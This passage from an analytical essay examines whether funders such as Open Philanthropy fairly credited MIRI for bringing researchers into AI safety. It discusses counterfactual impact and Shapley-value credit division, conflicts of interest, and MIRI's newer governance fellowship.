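Kidd objected to judging MATS by conversions. In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, he wrote that MATS mainly speeds people up, since many of its applicants are already skilled and would otherwise move to a research hub and email mentors who might not reply. If he is right, and MATS adds nobody to the field but brings 80 percent of its fellows into it a year early, each extra year of research costs $51,000, excluding the researcher's pay. For an AIRCS recruit who would otherwise have stayed out of the field and who works in it for five years, each extra year costs $19,000 to $42,000. On these figures,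 changing someone's career costs less per extra year of research than speeding it up, but the change is much harder to verify.

### After MIRI's workshops stopped

The field's growth after 2020 is a rough test of how replaceable MIRI was. Neither the summer fellowships nor AIRCS is known to have continued after early 2020. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) says that MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. By 2024 it was hiring and training staff for communications and for technical governance, which studies how governments could monitor and restrict AI development. If the field had still depended on MIRI for new people, it should have grown slowly after 2020.

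The number of technical researchers probably grew at least fourfold between 2020 and 2025, and by 2025 MATS alone had more alumni than the summer fellowships and AIRCS combined. Many places on the newer programmes don't lead to a job. By late 2025 safety organisations were short of senior people to supervise newcomers, so one more junior recruit was worth less than in 2015.

MIRI itself now recruits from these programmes. An early MATS alumnus worked with its Agent Foundations team. Peter Barnett, a researcher on its governance team, was an ERA fellow, and ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Cath Ge-Wang, who will work at MIRI on verifying that countries keep an agreement about AI. If MIRI can find staff through programmes run by others, a donor in the 2020s didn't need to fund MIRI to maintain the supply of recruits.

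The test has serious limits. ChatGPT drew general interest to AI from November 2022, and Kidd recalled that earlier that year almost everyone who proposed a project got money for it. The field would probably have grown quickly either way, and it might have grown faster with MIRI's workshops. Nearly two years also passed between the last AIRCS workshop and the five-person MATS pilot. AI Safety Camp continued during that time, but the yearly counts of researchers are too rough to show whether fewer people entered the field.

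None of this can show that MIRI was replaceable in 2015. When AIRCS stopped, dozens of alignment researchers worked at other organisations, and any of them could in principle mentor a newcomer. If MIRI's courses had ended in 2015, only a handful of people would have been left to teach. Open Philanthropy had also not yet begun making large grants in AI safety.

MIRI also contributed to the replacements. Hubinger was working there when he became the first MATS mentor, and Linda Linsefors, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, had been a MIRI intern in 2018. Kidd's interest came partly from reading Hubinger's work and partly from reading Paul Christiano's, which owed much less to MIRI. Someone would very likely have started programmes like these without MIRI, but perhaps later and with fewer people to teach them.

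A donor could still have tried to build an alternative before 2018. AI Safety Camp ran on small budgets and never had a grant from a major funder, so a lack of money did not stop anyone from starting it in 2016. It needed organisers and enough interested people. In 2018 it accepted about 80 percent of applicants, which suggests that few people were interested even then.

### MIRI's recruiting since 2025

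MIRI has started a fellowship again, this time for research on governing AI. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for a small eight-week programme in 2026. Possible projects included how to tell from a chip's physical signals whether it is training an AI model, and which legal powers a US president could use to halt AI development. Fellows would work remotely after a first week in Berkeley and receive $1,200 a week. Brewer and Barnett described finding full-time hires as "one of the main goals", and MIRI had said the same of its workshops a decade earlier.

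The programme depends much less on agent foundations than the old fellowships did. Someone who learns how to verify an international agreement on AI could use that knowledge at a government agency or another research group, so the secondary rationale applies better to these fellows than to most of the first summer's recruits. The new fellows are a small part of what a donor to MIRI pays for, though. MIRI did not say how many it wanted, but ten would cost $96,000 in stipends, about 1 percent of the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026.

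The governance team has also supervised junior researchers through other organisations' programmes. MIRI mentioned only in a footnote to its appeal for 2025 that it planned to do more of this, for people who might contribute to the team's own agenda or "to the field of technical governance more broadly". In the main text, it asked donors to help warn the public and policymakers about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and work out how governments could stop its development.

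MIRI also did not ask donors to reward it for having built the field. An employee answering questions about the appeal said that funding MIRI had once led to alignment research publications, and more recently to the governance team's work and the 2025 book. The employee did not mention the people MIRI had brought into AI safety. Since then MIRI has published memos for policymakers and started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. These may well interest new people in the subject, but MIRI mainly intends them to change what the public and governments do.

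Donors have responded generously to this new purpose. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, and that more than half of the roughly 350 donors had not given before. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures, gave $10 million, more than any general-support grant Open Philanthropy had recommended to MIRI. MIRI didn't report his reasons.

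## Were the indirect benefits counted honestly?

MIRI's current fundraising appeals hardly mention the people it brought into AI safety, but for several years funders gave it credit for them. Even funders who were candid about what they believed and how unsure they were could have reached the wrong total. For example, a funder might sincerely credit MIRI with ten researchers whom three other groups also claim.

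Candour is fairly easy to judge from what funders and MIRI published. For the accounting, five tests are useful:

1. Did the funder name the benefits before making the grant, or find them afterwards?
2. Was there a target that MIRI could have missed?
3. Did anyone divide the credit among all the contributors?
4. Did anyone subtract the harms?
5. Did someone without a stake in the answer check it?

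### What funders and MIRI disclosed

Open Philanthropy was unusually frank in 2016. It published its doubts about MIRI's research alongside its other reasons for giving. It also released the outside reviews of three of the papers and, with their permission, the reviews by three of its four technical advisers, all anonymously. MIRI's staff saw the explanation of the grant before publication and may have asked for softer wording, but it can't have been softened much, because Open Philanthropy still called most of the work unimpressive. Open Philanthropy did hold back its detailed reasons for thinking the research agenda had little potential, which it planned to add later.

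MIRI was frank too. In its fundraising appeal that autumn, it told donors that the grant was "not a full endorsement" and that Open Philanthropy disagreed with MIRI's approach, even though MIRI had an obvious interest in presenting the grant as a seal of approval.

When Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund explained his grant recommendations for EA Funds in 2019, he wrote that some grants had justifications that were easier to defend in public, but that he had tried to give the reasons that actually persuaded him.

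Funders explained their grants in less detail as the amounts grew. Open Philanthropy explained its $7.7 million grant of 2020 in a few sentences. An explanation that short gives readers less to check, though its length doesn't make it dishonest.

### Naming the benefits in advance

A funder who waits to see what succeeded before crediting an active organisation will nearly always find something to credit, even if the success was luck. If a group has a hand in 20 projects, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of turning out well through luck alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

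In 2016, Open Philanthropy clearly named one future benefit, a larger supply of careful safety researchers. Its other examples of MIRI's wider influence, such as the support for CFAR, had already happened. In 2019 it listed fellowships, workshops and internships that the new grant would help pay for, but didn't predict what they would achieve. That year, Habryka praised MIRI's community building only for past projects.

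MIRI's 2016 appeal was more specific about what extra money would do. It set a basic target of $750,000 and higher targets of $1 million and $1.25 million. Reaching the higher targets would make MIRI more confident about running several further programmes and about putting more effort into contact with universities, building up the field, and trying out potential hires and collaborators. During the fundraiser 251 donors gave $589,248, and by late December other gifts had brought the total to the basic target. Under MIRI's plan, then, donations that autumn mostly paid for things other than bringing people into the field, even when that was the donor's reason for giving.

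### A target that MIRI could have missed

Open Philanthropy could easily have set a target for recruitment. For example, it could have written in 2016 that it expected at least five of the next 50 summer fellows to be doing safety research outside MIRI two years after their course. If only two were, the programme would clearly have fallen short.

It let MIRI qualify for renewal through a new kind of benefit, but didn't specify which kind or how much. Most organisations would pass such a test after two years' work.

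Gregory Lewis did set a test that could be failed, though it was about MIRI's research rather than the indirect benefits. Commenting on the 2016 appeal, he found Open Philanthropy's review damning and thought its reasons for giving anyway, such as MIRI's help for SPARC and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, were "hardly a ringing endorsement". He bet Carl Shulman, another researcher interested in AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not think better of MIRI's research. Lewis lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

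The bet didn't settle whether Lewis was right about the other reasons. But it shows that people could make precise, falsifiable predictions about MIRI in 2016, and nobody seems to have made one about its fellowships.

### How one recruit can count three times

Suppose a programmer reads an essay about AI risk, attends a fellowship, talks to a career adviser and then becomes a safety researcher. If missing any one of the three would have kept her in her old job, each can accurately be credited with adding one researcher. Adding up those credits would count her three times.

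*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends such claims. If four organisations are each necessary for some benefit, then each one's counterfactual impact is the whole benefit, and so is the impact of all four together. These claims can all be correct, though that seems paradoxical, because each compares the real world with a different alternative, such as one without the essay or one without the fellowship. The benefit is double counted only when somebody adds the impacts together.

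Adding up full counterfactual claims can waste money. Suppose the essay, the fellowship and the adviser are all needed to recruit each researcher. The essay is free, the fellowship and the adviser cost $60,000 each per recruit, and a funder thinks one more researcher is worth $100,000. The fellowship and the adviser each look like a bargain, but a funder who pays for both spends $120,000 on something worth $100,000. If someone else has already paid for the fellowship, however, the funder is right to spend $60,000 on the adviser. Full counterfactual claims are therefore a good guide to a single decision when everything else is settled, but not for a funder who is paying for the whole chain.

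The claims can also add up to too little. Suppose the programmer needed the essay and then either the fellowship or the adviser. If one of those two had been missing, the other would still have brought her into the field, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. But if a funder had cut funding for both for that reason, she would not have entered the field.

### The Shapley value

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that effective altruists should divide credit using a method from game theory, the mathematics of how people's choices affect one another. A contributor's Shapley value is, roughly, what it would add on average if all the contributors arrived in random order, as the philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain. The essay, the fellowship and the adviser can arrive in six orders. In each order, one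 arrival completes what the programmer needs:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the set |
|---|---|
| Essay, fellowship, adviser | Fellowship |
| Essay, adviser, fellowship | Adviser |
| Fellowship, essay, adviser | Essay |
| Fellowship, adviser, essay | Essay |
| Adviser, essay, fellowship | Essay |
| Adviser, fellowship, essay | Essay |

The essay completes the set in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. The fellowship and the adviser get 1/6 each, and the shares add up to one recruit. Sempere reaches the same figures for an organisation with one job to fill and two equally good applicants. If the programmer had needed all three, whichever came last would always have completed the set, and each would get a third.

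A contributor's share of the credit falls as substitutes appear. If the fellowship is the only way to follow up on the essay, it gets half the credit. If there are two ways, each gets a sixth, and if there are three, each gets a twelfth. MIRI's first summer fellowship had almost no substitutes in 2015, whereas a similar course in 2022 would have had several. So the same course could deserve much less credit per recruit in 2022, even if the teaching were just as good.

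### The debate over dividing credit

Sempere argues for using the Shapley value because people who each try to maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. Each can claim all 15 units from the joint project, because it needed both contributions. Both therefore prefer it, although separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so using it leads them to the better choice.

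Critics reply that the method gives bad advice once other people have made up their minds. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project, Alice can complete it and add 15 units, or fund a separate project and add 10. Someone who simply compares 7.5 with 10 will tell her to do the separate project, which leaves the world worse off. (The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar objection to the idea that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of what the group achieves.)

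Defenders answer that this misapplies the method. Bob's gift is already settled, so only Alice has a choice left to make, and with one contributor the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. Some add that large funders watch one another and adjust their giving each year, so other people's decisions are less settled than they look.

Both sides' points apply to MIRI. A small donor in 2019 could take Open Philanthropy's grant as given and ask only what another $1,000 would add. Open Philanthropy could not reason this way about its own portfolio, because it was funding both MIRI and CFAR. If it had credited each of them with every fellow, it would have overestimated what its money had achieved.

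A more awkward problem with the Shapley value is that the shares depend on who counts as one contributor. Sempere gives the example of an Indian state that vaccinates children and a charity that reminds parents to bring them. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

The programmer's case has the same problem when one of the routes is MIRI's fellowship and the essay is by Yudkowsky:

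- If the essay is Yudkowsky's own work, MIRI gets credit only for the fellowship, which is 17 percent.
- If MIRI gets the credit for both, and they count as two contributors, its share is 83 percent.
- If MIRI counts as a single contributor that supplied both, its share is 100 percent, because it could have recruited her without the adviser.

The programmer's career is the same in all three cases. Open Philanthropy made a choice of this kind when it listed Yudkowsky's writings separately from MIRI in its 2020 survey.

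The method also requires guessing what every combination of contributors would have achieved, including combinations that never occurred. Côté and Steuwer accept that it could in principle give accurate estimates for charities whose results come in sudden jumps, but they think it needs far more information than anyone has about aid. There is no reason to think anyone has better information about AI safety careers. Sempere, who built an online calculator for the method, asked whether all this was just bean counting and admitted to having no good answer.

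### How funders divided the credit

The indirect benefits mostly weren't counted honestly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with helping to start CFAR and SPARC, but it didn't say how much of their later work it was crediting to MIRI, and it also funded both directly. The summer fellowship helped CFAR's case for a grant in 2016 and was one of the activities Open Philanthropy expected MIRI's 2019 grant to support. Open Philanthropy may have counted the fellowship's results twice, but nobody can tell because it put no figures on them.

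The exception is the 2020 survey, which split the credit for the joint programmes equally between MIRI and CFAR. The Shapley value gives equal shares to two partners who were both necessary. But CFAR's co-founder recommended the split, and it was wrong if one partner was easier to replace than the other.

Credit for the whole field overlaps in the same way. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that his organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning in 2015. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, and CFAR claimed a part in founding the Future of Life Institute, whose January 2015 conference made the subject more respectable. The field may have needed the ideas, the conference and the money. If so, each group can fairly claim to have made it possible, but a donor can't give each one full credit and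 then add up the credits.

Funders also risked counting the same endorsement more than once. Habryka supported MIRI partly because others he trusted did, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. But MIRI had influenced Tallinn's views on AI risk, and its conversations with Open Philanthropy had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to work on the subject. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion when it made its first grant to MIRI in 2018. A donor who saw that all three funders supported MIRI might have thought they had each judged it independently, when they had partly relied on one another and on MIRI.

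### Subtracting the harms

Open Philanthropy took harm more seriously than funders often do. When it published its reasons for the 2016 grant, it included its concern that MIRI was putting researchers off. In its survey, "hindered a lot" subtracted as many points from an organisation's score as "helped a lot" added.

It didn't say how much the harm reduced the grant, though, and the size of the harm could reverse the answer. As an invented example, suppose MIRI brings 20 researchers into the field, but its manner keeps out five professors who would each have contributed as much as three of those researchers. The field still gains the equivalent of five researchers. If MIRI keeps out seven, the field loses the equivalent of one.

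Open Philanthropy's 2016 list of harms also left out the largest potential one, that people around MIRI might have sped up AI development. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel six years earlier.

In EA Funds' 2019 explanation, Habryka considered only the harm that more funding might do, such as attracting people who wanted to exploit MIRI. He credited LessWrong, CFAR and Yudkowsky's writings with helping to create the community, without asking whether they had also done harm.

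### Who checked?

Outside academics reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy in 2016, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy is known to have reviewed its claims about recruitment and the people MIRI had helped. The academics judged the research unfavorably, and the grant then depended heavily on these other claims, which had received much less scrutiny.

According to Lewis, several of the Open Philanthropy staff involved had worked with MIRI. He took this as a reason to doubt MIRI's claim that even experts needed long conversations with it to appreciate its work. Past ties can also bias a review. Open Philanthropy took some care to avoid this by asking for recent papers, partly because some older ones might include work by Paul Christiano, who was now one of its reviewers.

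When Habryka evaluated CFAR for the Long-Term Future Fund, he was technically a CFAR employee. He disclosed this in EA Funds' explanation and added that he worked in the same building as CFAR's staff. He felt no pressure to spare the organisation but was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals. He criticised CFAR at length, and then recommended $150,000 for it. The fund's managers marked possible conflicts of interest in their voting spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether the person concerned should withdraw from the vote.

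Some advisers to the 2020 survey had similar ties, because they worked at organisations it was rating. Open Philanthropy disclosed this and called it a possible source of bias. It kept private the weights it gave to respondents' careers. This spared people the embarrassment of a public ranking, but it means that only a small group can check the weighted results. Six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it, and it gave all six the same weight so that nobody had to rank them.

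Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a judgement, but it doesn't correct the judgement, because nobody can say how much more critical Habryka would have been if he had worked in another building.

In a field this small, people with no ties to MIRI usually knew little about its work, so it was reasonable to rely on insiders to judge a theory about uncertainty in mathematics. This does not justify relying on them to judge recruitment, because an outsider who knew nothing about the theory could have called the former fellows and asked what they were doing. CFAR came closest to this when it wrote about its own alumni, but it chose the cases itself.

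### Benefits nobody could foresee

In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to do good in unforeseen ways again. One objection is that this reasoning could justify a grant to almost any energetic group with one past success. If nothing good happens in two years, the funder can say that the unforeseen benefits are still to come. Habryka's trust in MIRI had a similar weakness. He was so impressed by its staff's integrity that he expected them often to be right even when he couldn't understand what they were doing. His opinion of the staff may have been reasonable, but trusting them this way made their mistakes harder to notice.

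An employee of MIRI defended this kind of freedom in the discussion of its 2025 appeal, saying that MIRI wanted to try unusual things that each had a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". The employee quoted a colleague who joked about being on a salary because wages are for people who can show the value of their work within an hour.

The best reply to the objection is that new fields rarely offer better evidence. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls, and that this is especially true of "hits-based" giving, in which a few great successes are meant to make up for many failures.

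Côté and Steuwer's work suggests another reason for patience. They imagine a farmer who wants to move a rock too heavy for one person. The first worker to arrive achieves nothing alone, and the second seems to achieve everything, although both are necessary. The first organisation in a new field may likewise seem useless until others join it, and a funder who insists on early results would never pay for it.

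Berger cites MATS as an early bet that paid off. He writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that the funder made its first grant to what became MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 to a side project run by a few students connected with Stanford. Such grants felt "highly speculative at the time", and a funder that required proof would have rejected this one.

But Berger chose MATS because it succeeded. Suppose a funder made 40 such grants, for $10 million in total, and only one of them produced anything like MATS. The $10 million might still have been well spent, but readers would need to know about the other 39 grants to judge. The students had also stated a goal, which was to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Nobody could foresee how large the programme would become, but anyone could have checked after two years whether engineers were getting jobs. Open Philanthropy had nothing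 similar to check with MIRI, because it hoped only for some unspecified good.

The reply therefore works well for a small grant that the funder will reconsider soon, such as Open Philanthropy's one-year grant in 2016. By 2020, Open Philanthropy had watched MIRI for years and could have asked for evidence about the fellowships and workshops, so an appeal to surprises would have been a much weaker reason for that year's grant.

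### Looking back on the grants

Funders and MIRI's staff have published some reflections on this period, but mostly about things other than recruitment and community building. Berger's letter is about Coefficient Giving's record as a whole, and Soares's judgement was that MIRI's engineering-heavy research had largely failed.

The sharpest dispute is over whether Open Philanthropy's published reasons were the ones that mattered. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled its staff telling him that whether MIRI got money would largely depend on two of the organization's beliefs: that human-level AI was probably about 30 years away, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe was below 10 percent. He thought both beliefs were badly wrong and asked people who had been there to correct him if his account was unfair.

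One researcher who replied had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI when Open Philanthropy was funding it. He agreed that these were roughly the funder's views around 2020, but doubted that they had much effect on its technical grants. He argued that people can do more about AI that arrives soon, so a funder will plan for that case even if it thinks early arrival is unlikely. He also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder didn't want its grantees to adopt its views.

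Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The commenter said the speakers took the possibility of early AI seriously but wanted to keep this confidential, in case others were encouraged to start building AI. If that is right, some of the funder's advisers were less candid about AI than the funder was about MIRI on its grant pages. But this account is one person's memory of the talk, and nobody else can check it.

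The two beliefs would have affected the case for recruitment in opposite ways. If AI is 30 years away, a student who attends a fellowship has time to become a senior researcher, which makes recruitment more valuable. If a catastrophe is unlikely, there is less for the student to prevent. Open Philanthropy didn't explain how either belief had affected the value it placed on MIRI's recruits.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, urges people to demand "honest public conversations about what happened and what should have happened" in the field, and to consider who is willing to have them when deciding whom to fund or work for. MIRI's strategy would be an obvious subject for such a conversation, since the institute spent years on a research programme that did not achieve what it hoped.

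Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI seems to have published a review of what became of the 300 to 350 people who attended the summer fellowships and AIRCS. Open Philanthropy paid each respondent $200 for its long survey in 2020. Paying all the attendees at that rate would have cost at most $70,000, about 0.5 percent of Open Philanthropy's general-support grants to MIRI.
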